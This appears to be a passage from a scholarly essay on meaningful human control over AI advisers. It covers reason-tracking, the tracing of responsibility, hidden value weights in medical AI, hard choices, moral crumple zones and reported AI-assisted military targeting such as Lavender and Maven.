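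Even for a single person, "the relevant reasons" could mean many things. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a driver whose car steers right. Her intention to leave the motorway explains the turn, but so do her plan to go home, her wish to be in bed early and her hope of doing well at work, each of which is a reason for the one before.

They arrange such reasons on a *proximity scale*. *Proximal* reasons, such as the intention to brake now, are close to a single act. *Distal* reasons are further from it, starting with plans and extending to values and social norms. Distal reasons usually come earlier, are more complex, and affect behaviour through the proximal ones. A reason's place on the scale depends only on this order and not on the length of any delay, so an operator on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars has a proximal intention even though the vehicle turns some 14 minutes later. The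 scale also helps to sort people by the reasons they supply. Drivers typically supply the proximal reasons, and governments, through law, supply some of the most distal.

A fatal crash in 2016 shows why the difference matters. A Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road, and the driver, who was supposed to be supervising, did nothing. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car was fully responsive to his proximal intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it was not responsive to his plan to arrive safely, because it missed the lorry and had no way of detecting that he was in no state to take over and then slowing to a halt by itself.

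They then give a simple rule with two clauses, which a designer might adopt:

1. Respond to a proximal reason when no more distal reason conflicts with it, and otherwise disregard it.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first clause allows.

In their illustration, Lucy is driving home through dense fog. She dislikes the autopilot and takes the wheel, and the car lets her, because her wish to drive doesn't conflict with any more distal reason. Then a wrecked car appears in her lane. Her intention to drive straight on now conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car cuts the engine and swerves around the wreck.

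In hiring, for example, Herbert's wish to clear the list before lunch is a proximal reason, while his aim of finding the best manager and the law against discrimination are more distal. A system built on the rule would let him work quickly until doing so risked passing over the best candidate or breaking that law.

Decisions can also fail to follow distal reasons when each one looks fine on its own. Baum, Kiener and colleagues imagine software that manages a research leader's correspondence. The software has a sensible reason for declining each meeting, but over a week most of the meetings it declines are with students, whom she is committed to supporting. That software acts by itself, but advice could produce the same pattern. Herbert could approve forty rejections that are each defensible but fall mostly on people who took time off to raise children. He would have to look at all forty together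 to notice.

Remote reasons are not always weightier, which is a problem for the two-clause rule. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's second story, John comes upon the same accident, knows he ought to help, and tries to drive past. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and assist. Many readers will approve of the result, but under the same rule the car would enforce a bad law just as firmly. In a personnel office, a long-standing company preference for people who "fit in" is more remote than Herbert's intention to keep April on the list, so the rule would favour the preference.

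Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the rule is only an example, and that a designer who cared more about individual freedom could write one that put some proximal reasons first. They accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. This defends the scale, but only as a way of sorting reasons, not of weighing them. Kozlovski doubts that a proximity value could weigh reasons at all, because some have no common unit of measurement.

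### Good reasons and the reasons people act on

The proximity scale contains intentions, plans, values and norms. Veluwenkamp objects that none of these is, strictly speaking, a reason, and that designers need to know exactly what their system should follow. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts for or against an act. A *motivating reason* is the consideration a person acts on. Following Donald Davidson, Veluwenkamp describes it as a belief combined with a desire. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is going to stay dry, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason. The distinction applies along the whole proximity scale, since people can be mistaken about what to do this minute and about what to do with their lives.

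Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons. An addict who takes a drug wants the high and believes the drug will provide it, so her behaviour follows her motivating reasons perfectly. On theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's, she is not in control, because she cannot act on her good reasons to stop. The tracking condition gets much of its plausibility from those theories, so it ought to concern the same kind of reason.

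His argument matters for advice. Suppose developers train a hiring system on Herbert's past decisions. It will closely follow his motivating reasons, along with his prejudices and his mistakes about what foreign job titles mean, and he will seldom disagree with it. A system that followed normative reasons would give him the contrary advice he needs when he is wrong.

But the argument leads to trouble over whose reasons the system follows. An *agent-relative* reason belongs to a particular person, as when someone should visit a woman because she is his mother. An *agent-neutral* reason is a reason for anybody, as when the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp reasons as follows:

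1. An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. According to its proponents, tracking does an important part of that work, because the people whose reasons the system follows are the people in control.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot do it, because any reason the operator has is also a reason for the designer.

So anyone who accepts the first two claims must hold that some normative reasons are agent-relative and reject classical utilitarianism and many similar theories. That is a serious drawback in a design standard that people with different moral views are supposed to share.

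Veluwenkamp sees three solutions. The first is to accept the drawback of denying that all reasons are agent-neutral. The second is to return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone because they are states of a person's mind, but the account would then lose its support from theories of responsibility. The third, which he prefers, is to reject the second claim. Tracking would then establish only whether a system follows the right reasons, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible. This would also resolve the case of the unlawful commander, who could still be responsible for using the weapon even though it would fail to track any good reason.

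Baum, Kiener and colleagues try to keep the link between tracking and responsibility by appealing to roles. A duty of confidentiality may rest on reasons that everyone shares, but it binds the research leader as a member of her institution, and her commitment to students binds her as their supervisor. They argue that if a system follows the reasons she has because of her role, it follows *her* reasons. They accept that this limits the account to cases where someone has such a role.

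Herbert does occupy such a role, so the proposal looks promising for advised decisions. Yet several roles can generate the same reason. As personnel manager, Herbert must not discriminate against April, the developer must not build software that discriminates against her, and the directors must not buy it. A decision that varies with her merits and not with her race follows the reasons of all three, and one that goes wrong fails to follow any of them. Tracking therefore can't identify which of them is responsible for the decision. Something else has to, which is a point in favour of Veluwenkamp's preferred solution.

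Kozlovski raises a different objection. A gambling addict tells an automated car to drive him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The normative reasons all count against the trip, so a car that tracked only normative reasons would apparently have to refuse. That seems wrong, although it does seem right for the car to refuse if its user, out of revenge, tells it to run over a neighbour's flower bed.

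Veluwenkamp could answer that people's entitlement to run their own lives is a normative reason, and that it should count heavily in what a car does. This is plausible for the journey, but less so when a child's education is at stake. The objection is also somewhat weaker when the machine only advises. A financial program can recommend against the trip and leave the decision to the gambler. If he then goes, he and the program together have failed to act on the best reasons, but he has still made the decision himself.

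### Limits set in advance

Kozlovski finds another reply to the gambling case in a proposal by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. Car engineers use the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work, such as certain roads and weather. A human driver is responsible outside those conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers of any system that combines people and AI to also define a *moral* operational design domain, which covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, a hammer can be used as a weapon, but its morally acceptable use is driving nails.

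The main hiring example is software that scores recorded video interviews. It learns from interviews with current employees and from their performance reviews to link facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity. To define its moral domain, designers would have to find out what matters to everyone affected. The employer may want less discrimination and more applicants, while the applicants may care about how they present themselves. The designers would then write down what they found and constrain the software accordingly, for instance by forbidding it to use some kinds of evidence.

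In the gambler's case, the domain could specify that the car must not override a passenger's choice of destination and may leave the road only in an emergency. The car would then go to the casino but would not drive over the flower bed. Most people want these outcomes, but the domain produces them only because somebody has already judged that destinations are up to the passenger. The domain cannot replace that moral judgement, but recording it is useful because the people it affects can then see it and object.

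More seriously, no list of limits will anticipate every case. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the boundaries will remain blurred, because people disagree about morality and many of the things that matter are hard to measure. They reply that humans, not the software, must decide when to leave the domain, and may decide not to use AI at all. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, similarly holds that control and responsibility should pass properly to people when a system leaves its moral domain.

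A car can mark that moment with an alarm. An advised decision may have no such moment, because the person is the decision-maker throughout and an unreliable ranking looks just like a reliable one. If April describes her experience in a letter that the software does not process, her case lies outside the domain, but Herbert sees only that she ranks fourth. He will discover the problem only if he knows what the software leaves out and looks at enough of her application to see that it matters. The reply therefore works only if the person can still recognise unusual cases, and a manager who approves everything unread cannot do that, however good his adviser is on ordinary cases.

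## Value judgements inside the advice, and choices that reasons leave open

An adviser can get every fact right and still recommend something that its user would reject on reflection. To turn facts about a patient or an applicant into a recommendation, a system has to decide how much each consideration should count, which is a question of value. Medical decision analysis, a method from the 1950s, separates questions of fact from questions of value, whereas a bare recommendation combines them. As Yu, Healey and colleagues explain in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (2024), the method estimates the *probabilities* of the possible outcomes separately from their *utilities*, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be.

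### A weight that reverses the advice

In this invented example, a patient has a 10 per cent chance of a serious infection, and the only drug that works has harsh side effects. The doctor could miss a real infection or treat a patient who doesn't have one. If the harm of needless treatment is 1 and the harm of a missed infection is *M*, waiting has an expected harm of 0.1 × *M*, and treating has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1.

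| Harm of a missed infection (*M*) | Expected harm of waiting | Expected harm of treating | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Wait |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Either |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.9 | Treat |

The chance of infection is the same in all three rows. A doctor who considers a missed infection five times as bad as needless treatment ought to wait, but a system that counts it as 20 times as bad will recommend the drug. If her screen shows only "treat", she cannot tell whether the system has detected something in the blood results or weighs the two mistakes differently than she does. Another blood test might resolve a disagreement about the facts, but it would not settle how bad a missed infection is.

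Few systems contain a single labelled number like *M*. In language models, the value judgements come partly from the training text and partly from people whom developers hire to rate the models' answers. Yu and colleagues note that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, relied on about 40 such contractors. To show how users can steer a model towards different values, they gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who is rather short for no known medical reason. Growth hormone would mean two years of daily injections and perhaps two extra centimetres. They presented the case three times, telling the model to take the perspective of the doctor, the insurer or the parents. Without such an instruction, the model would still give a default recommendation, which would reflect values that nobody in the consulting room had chosen.

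### Whose values the decision expresses

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that hidden values threaten responsibility in the sense of attributability. In his example, a recruiter called Susan wants a diverse staff, sometimes puts team spirit first, and is wary of workaholics. She uses software that recommends candidates. She broadly understands how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education, or what it does with a candidate's stated commitment to diversity. His argument runs roughly as follows:

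1. A decision is attributable to a person to the extent that it reflects that person's value judgements.
2. A recommendation presupposes value judgements about the aim of the decision, the acceptable means, and how much the side effects matter.
3. When a person follows the recommendation, those judgements can strongly influence the decision.
4. They count as the person's own only if the person has some insight into them and endorses them. Happening to share them is not enough.
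5. So if Susan follows the software without grasping its value judgements, the decision is to that extent not attributable to her.

Zeiser calls the result an *attributability gap*. The argument shows that the decision may fail to express Susan's values, but not that it expresses nobody's. If her employer deliberately set the weights, the decision may express the employer's values. The claim that nobody's values are expressed is more plausible for a kind of medical software that Zeiser describes. The software learns from how doctors have treated breast cancer in the past and scores each treatment by how likely doctors would be to choose it. If some of those doctors favoured aggressive treatment and others feared the side effects, the scores may reflect a compromise that none of them would defend.

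One might reply that people can endorse a judgement they did not originate. Doctors absorb their values from teachers, colleagues and guidelines, and we still consider their decisions their own. Zeiser agrees, and his first strategy for avoiding the gap is to let people see and endorse the values in the system. If a doctor learns that the system counts a missed infection as 20 times as bad as needless treatment, thinks about it and agrees, then the decision to treat is hers.

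The case is harder if the doctor would have agreed with the weight but never asked about it. Zeiser's view implies that the decision is not fully hers. Yet he supports the endorsement strategy with an intuition from Zheng's work on implicit bias: people who would endorse the influence of a bias if they knew about it seem responsible for their biased behaviour in a way that others do not. The doctor, too, would endorse the weight if she knew about it. Zeiser could answer that an implicit bias is already part of someone's psychology, whereas the weight came from outside and needs her actual agreement to become hers. This seems a fair answer, but it means that the gap depends on where a value came from as well as on whether the person shares it.

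The doctor might instead endorse the system as a whole because she trusts the committee that chose it. Her reliance on the system would then be attributable to her, but it would reveal little about how she regards missed infections.

Zeiser does not claim that every borrowed value creates a serious problem. People also take on others' value judgements when they rely on scientific studies or testimony. He suggests that attributability comes in degrees, and that a decision expresses nobody's values only at one extreme. He also suggests that a gap in attributability matters more in decisions where individual judgement is important.

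His second strategy is to adjust the system to its user's values. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of clinical language models, gives some reason to doubt that telling a model about those values is enough. The four families of models it tested acknowledged patients' stated values in every trial outside the control condition, but the average aggressiveness of the treatment they recommended shifted by only 0.5 to 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. It is unclear how large a shift would have been right, because the models rated their own recommendations and nobody had checked the scale against doctors' judgements. Still, the finding suggests that a model's mention of a patient's values is poor evidence that those values determined the advice.

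Zeiser also considers restricting the system to description, so that it reports a risk and the person decides what to do about it. This helps, but descriptions can contain value judgements too. Yu and colleagues cite an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate according to whether the patient was Black, to make it more accurate. Hospitals objected that the adjustment could delay patients' eligibility for a transplant, among other concerns, and a national task force recommended a new equation without race. Although the equation only produced an estimate, choosing its inputs meant weighing accuracy against fairness.

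### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

In the cases so far, there might have been a correct value for *M* that the doctor or the system had got wrong. Kozlovski discusses choices that have no correct answer. He uses the term *reasons underdetermination* for a choice in which the reasons neither make one option better nor make the two equally good.

Kozlovski's main example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is an irrevocable choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If neither career is better, Raz thinks it would still be absurd to conclude that they have exactly the same value. He calls such options *incommensurate*. Kozlovski distinguishes this from *incommensurability*, the lack of a common unit of measurement. A choice can involve incommensurable values and still be easy. There is no unit of justice, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of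 their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas.

Philosophers test for such cases by slightly improving one option. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) uses an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. You have tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and neither tastes better to you. If they were exactly equal, you should prefer the pie once whipped cream has improved it. Often you still don't, so they were not equal. You also know exactly how both taste to you, so it is hard to attribute the difficulty to ignorance.

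The infection example can show the same structure. Suppose that reasonable doctors may set *M* anywhere from 5 to 20, so that some permissible weights favour waiting and others favour treating. If the drug were slightly gentler, so that needless treatment had a harm of 0.9 instead of 1, the balance point would fall from 9 to 8.1. That is still inside the permissible range, so the choice would remain open. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses a model of this kind, which Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz developed. Wang also notes that a minority of philosophers think that in such cases one option is always better or the two are equal, but we don't know which. Even if they are right, a doctor who cannot discover the correct weight still has to decide without it.

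There are two main views about how to settle such a choice. Some philosophers think the choice arises because words like "better" are vague, so people may settle it by adopting a more precise meaning. A hospital could stipulate that *M* is 12, for example. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, also see vagueness in debates about safe and ethical AI, but argue that mathematics alone cannot resolve it. They argue that people must deliberate about how developers build a system and where others use it.

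Chang rejects the vagueness view and holds that two options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. A person can then *commit* to one of them, which creates a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits to music makes it the right choice for them, and partly makes themselves who they are. Goodman contrasts this with *drifting*, which means choosing an option without putting oneself behind it.

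The idea that a commitment can create a reason is easiest to accept when people are choosing their own careers. It is less clear that a doctor's commitment could give her a reason to choose one treatment over another for someone else. The patient's commitment seems more relevant, and the doctor may have to help the patient reach it.

### What open choices do to tracking and responsibility

Kozlovski argues that none of the proposed ways of tracking reasons deals with such cases. Good reasons can leave a choice open, limits on what a system may consider still leave choices open within those limits, and the proximity scale cannot weigh reasons that have no common unit.

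Kozlovski illustrates the problem with a mutiny. Soldiers rebel over unpaid wages, poor conditions or extended service, and their commanding officer must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation in deciding how to respond. Officers have ended some mutinies by negotiation and others with executions. A programmer could give every consideration a number and calculate the best response, but Kozlovski considers this absurd, because more data or computing power would not reveal a best response where several are valid.

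This argument is convincing about the calculation, but less so about tracking. A system could still track the reasons that rule options out, and so advise against executing soldiers who had only asked for their wages. If the reasons permit both an amnesty and a short prison term, a system that recommends either has not obviously failed to track them. The problem is that it presents one permissible option as the best, and the officer may then be unable to explain the choice.

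In Kozlovski's other two examples, the choice is hard to explain. A meal-planning system recommends a banana for dessert instead of a pear, and gives the banana's creaminess as the reason. But the pear's sweetness is also a good feature, so the explanation doesn't show why anyone should prefer the banana. The same problem matters far more when a system recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B. An explanation that cites A's age or number of children leaves out the factors that favour B. Kozlovski accepts that such an explanation might be enough for accountability, since it could show that the recommendation did not rest on a plainly bad reason. But the doctor must also answer to B, and for that she needs to know how the system weighed the patients' claims against each other.

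She should not have to prove that A had the better claim, because a doctor who chose without advice could not prove that either if the reasons left the choice open. That doctor could say that both patients had strong claims and that she gave priority to the one who had waited longer. A doctor advised by an AI system can give a similar answer only if she knows that the choice was open and how the system settled it.

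If she does not know, she may find it hard to object. People usually contest advice by pointing to a mistake, and here there may be none. A doctor who leaned towards B will see that the case for A is reasonable, and her own view will seem a mere preference. Kozlovski suggests that this perplexity may discourage people from contesting recommendations and weaken their sense that their decisions are their own. He offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible. The cumulative effect could also be large, because a doctor who gives way in a hundred open cases will have decided all of them by the system's values, even though each decision is defensible.

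Current language models give firm advice on questions that divide doctors. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues wrote 50 cases with the help of a language model and had physicians review them. Each case offered two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. In 24 of the cases, neither option had the support of more than 70 per cent of a panel of 25 American physicians. The researchers put each case to 12 language models ten times. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of cases, and its answers varied no more when the physicians disagreed. The models often acknowledged values on both sides, but their recommendations would rarely have shown a doctor that her colleagues would disagree.

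The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because each physician answered each case only once and individual physicians might be just as consistent if asked ten times. Disagreement among physicians also does not prove that the reasons left the choice open, since some of them may have been wrong. And most of the models had priorities within the range Chandak and colleagues found among the physicians. The larger worry is scale. Different doctors bring different values to their patients, but if they all consult the same model, its values could influence every decision.

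### Withholding advice, showing the trade-off, or asking for a commitment

One remedy is for the adviser to stay silent when a choice is open. Goodman argues that AI cannot and should not resolve such choices, and Kozlovski counts him among those who want systems to make no recommendation in these cases. If open choices are common, however, such an adviser might seldom say anything useful.

Silence would not keep value judgements out of the system either. Goodman gives the example of hiring software meant to be fair to both sexes. Its designers could aim for men and women to have the same chance of a recommendation, or for similar applicants to get similar results whatever their sex. These aims can conflict, and Goodman thinks competing conceptions of fairness are on a par, so the designers must commit to one before the software ranks anybody.

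The system must also recognise which choices are open, and Wang argues that current designs cannot. A system that reduces every option to one score will always find a winner or a tie. A system can instead list every option that no other option beats in all respects, but such a list includes easy choices as well as hard ones. Measures of a model's uncertainty do not help, because a model may be uncertain about a question that has a definite answer. Wang writes about systems that choose for themselves, but the same limits apply to systems that calculate recommendations.

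Wang suggests running several sets of permissible weights together and treating a choice as hard when they lead to different recommendations. In the infection example, weights of 5 and 20 lead to opposite recommendations at a 10 per cent chance of infection, so the system would flag the choice. At 30 per cent, both lead to treatment, so the system could recommend the drug. Wang has not tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive. Someone would also have to decide which weights are permissible.

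People may not treat an AI system's silence as neutral, either. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure described in written cases. An AI system scored the likelihood of three possible causes. For some clinicians, it withheld the scores that were probably wrong and displayed a message that it deferred to them. These clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood a missing score expressed no opinion. They still failed to give a needed treatment 42 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent when clinicians worked without AI and 41 per cent when they saw the wrong scores.

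Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the patient did not have the condition, or may have thought more about the conditions that still had scores. Withholding scores did bring needless treatment back down to about the level without AI. The withheld scores concerned diagnoses, which have right answers, so clinicians might react differently when an AI withholds advice on a question of value. But designers cannot assume that when an AI withholds advice, people will decide as they would without an AI.

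Another remedy is to show the trade-off. Instead of "treat", the doctor's screen could read "treatment is better if you consider a missed infection more than nine times as bad as needless treatment". She would then know what the advice depends on and could discuss it with the patient. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports a more general proposal, from a project led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, for labels that reveal the values in clinical AI tools. A label could warn the doctor that a tool favours aggressive treatment, but it would not show her whether that had changed the advice for this patient.

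Showing the trade-off takes time, and it works best when there are only a few things to weigh. Kozlovski points out that a system may use thousands of variables that each contribute slightly, and that precise weights can give a false impression of structure. Patients may also not have decided how they would make the trade-off. Researchers can help them work out a preference by asking, for example, how many years of life in poor health they would exchange for fewer years in good health. But Yu and colleagues warn that such methods are slow and that the answers depend on how the question is asked.

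The remaining option is to leave the commitment to the person. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices and bring in a human when one arises. She holds that tossing a coin is permissible when a choice is hard because of uncertainty or vagueness, but that when the options are on a par, the comparison between them never justifies a coin toss. Her proposal is for machines that choose on people's behalf, but it also suits systems that only give advice. A system could rule out the worse options, tell the doctor that the remaining two are both reasonable, and ask her and the patient to choose.

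This preserves attributability better than silence or disclosure alone, because the person knows that the choice expresses their values. It still requires the system to recognise open choices, and it takes time, which Wang notes is scarce in driving and some medical decisions. It also allows people in the same position to get different results. This is acceptable when two patients with the same infection want different things, but much harder to defend when two patients need the same organ and the outcome depends on which doctor is on duty.

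For organs, people can make the commitment publicly and in advance. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of possible rules for distributing livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances reduces regional inequality but increases transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. The researchers eliminated the rules that did worse than another rule on every measure, plotted the gains and losses under each remaining rule, and left the choice to policymakers. Once policymakers adopt a rule, a doctor can cite it to explain a recommendation to patient B, although it expresses the policymakers' values, which she may not share.

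## The tracing condition: who can answer for the decision

A public rule for sharing out livers at least has authors who can explain it. Many advised decisions have nobody so well placed to explain them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven designed their tracing condition to rule out such cases. It requires that at least one person among those who design, deploy or use a system meet both of these requirements:

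1. The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects because of the role they occupy.

The person who can answer for the decision could be a designer or a director and not the one who makes it. If Veluwenkamp is right that tracking cannot identify who is responsible, we have to rely on tracing alone to do so.

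### Both kinds of understanding in one person

The tracing condition takes its name from cases like drunk driving, where the driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to the earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea so that responsibility can also trace back to someone else. A pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if the aircraft's systems leave the pilot unable to avoid a collision, one of those people may be at fault. But the pilot should have checked beforehand, or had someone check, that the equipment would let a pilot do what a pilot ought to do, and designers should make that check reasonably easy. Similarly, before Herbert first uses the ranking, he should ask what it leaves out, and the developer should make the answer easy to find.

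The same person must both know the system's limits and feel responsible for the results of using it. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases, programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that this is their job, but they overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Nobody intends any misuse, but there is a responsibility gap because no single person meets both requirements.

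The same thing could easily happen in hiring. The developer knows that the software ignores covering letters, but assumes that managers will read them. Herbert accepts that the decision is his, but he thinks the software has read everything. So nobody reads April's letter, which the developer could have prevented by telling Herbert that the software ignores covering letters.

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing should ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as identify someone to blame afterwards. So it matters that neither the developer nor Herbert alone understands all that is needed, even if together they do. If each has only half of the understanding, they will not prevent the harm unless they talk to each other.

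As with the epistemic condition, Herbert cannot escape responsibility by not reading the manual. But an employer cannot enable people to understand a system just by instructing them to. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this just because official procedures require it.

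### Authority without ability

The limits that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues place on responsibility and authority help designers to spot such cases. They come from earlier work by Flemisch and others on human-machine systems, and amount to an inequality:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Authority is the control that a person's position allows. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. A driver cannot steer a car that has no steering wheel, and has little chance of avoiding danger if the car sounds its alarm at the last second. An employer has no control over a hiring system that shows its assessments only after the selection has ended. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that whoever exerts more control should carry more responsibility. If responsibility does not follow control, people who lack the means to intervene are there only as scapegoats.

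An "overrule" button gives Herbert authority, but he may still be unable to use it well. He won't know that the software ignores covering letters unless he is trained, and he can't check the rank it gives without information about the case. If he has an hour for three hundred applications, he has 12 seconds for each.

Herbert may also have less authority to overrule the software than his job description suggests. Suppose his director demands a written defence whenever he overrules it, never asks about the times he follows it, and counts each disagreement against him at his annual review. How far this excuses him depends on what he would risk by overruling the software. Having to fill in a form is no excuse, as the comparison with Matilda showed, but a real threat of dismissal would at least reduce the blame he deserves.

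Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, reports similar points made by experts on military decision support at a panel discussion. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked whether users have time to deliberate and the information they need to make the context-specific judgements the law requires. He also wanted militaries to test these systems and learn their limits, so that users can challenge their recommendations. Otherwise the person may become a "rubber stamp". Another panellist, Klaudia Klonowska, criticised meaningful human control for treating control as either present or absent, when having five hours rather than one makes a large difference. Her criticism is fair, and it applies to the inequality too. Ability comes in degrees, so it seems best to let responsibility vary by degree too.

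If the inequality only limits blame, an employer could protect managers from blame by keeping them ignorant and rushed, and nobody would be responsible for the results. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add two demands to prevent this. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about a system's design, deployment or use should know that they are responsible for it. It should also be easy to trace any outcome to the human decisions that led to it, which means keeping records of those decisions. If Herbert had 12 seconds for April, the records should show who set his workload. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that these demands may go beyond the original tracing condition.

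### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often goes no further than the person closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator who had limited control over a technological system takes the blame for what it did, which protects the system.

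One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

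Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

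These operators made mistakes, and Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. So being in a moral crumple zone does not make someone innocent. But Elish argues that the blame was out of proportion to the control these people had, and that it drew attention away from designers, managers and regulators.

Elish also says the term means more than "scapegoat", because the way organisations define a working system can shift blame onto a person without anyone intending it. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. Similarly, if a supplier sells a ranking program on the understanding that managers will verify every result, any bad result counts as a manager's failure to verify it.

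The related term *liability sink* refers to a person who absorbs legal and financial liability for harm that others helped to cause. Elish uses the similar phrase "liability sponge". A later section covers the evidence on how courts and the public divide blame. Blame does not always fall on a person in this way. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technician could not have seen the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it.

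Someone who takes advice seems more exposed to blame than these operators were. The pilots of Flight 447 took over from a machine that had been flying the aircraft, and anyone could see that it had a part in what happened. Herbert makes every decision himself, so a supplier can always say that its product only made a suggestion.

### Approving targets

Military targeting is the hardest case for the tracing condition, because approvals may take seconds and mistakes kill people. The most detailed claims concern Lavender, a system that six Israeli intelligence officers described in Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak had marked as many as 37,000. After intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred and found about 90 per cent of the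 results correct, the army allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The army denies this account. In a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024, it said that it uses no AI system to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify each target. The officers spoke anonymously, so their account is hard for outsiders to check.

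If the officers are right, the content of the check was a bigger problem than its length. Confirming that a target is a man does not reveal whether the system has marked the wrong man, so an officer who spent an hour on the check would have missed nearly all the same errors. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the system would have wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people, although that rate comes from a sample and the army did not attack everyone on the list.

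However, the officers' account does not clearly describe a responsibility gap, because whoever authorised the policy presumably knew the error rate and had the power to demand a better check. That person would meet both parts of the tracing condition, even if the officer who had 20 seconds did not.

Less is known about Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir. Newsweek (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek also describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

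A day has 86,400 seconds, so the most that each of 1,000 targets could have received in that day depends on how many people were reviewing them:

| Reviewers working non-stop for 24 hours | Time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

The number of reviewers is unknown, and so is the time analysts spent preparing the targets, which could have been far longer than any figure in the table. The arithmetic therefore cannot show that the review was careless. But long preparation does not guarantee a good decision, because intelligence goes out of date. Even if analysts studied a building carefully some years ago, the final reviewer still has to find out what the building is now.

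Palantir says that there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike, if any. The Next Web (June 2026) reported his remarks in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

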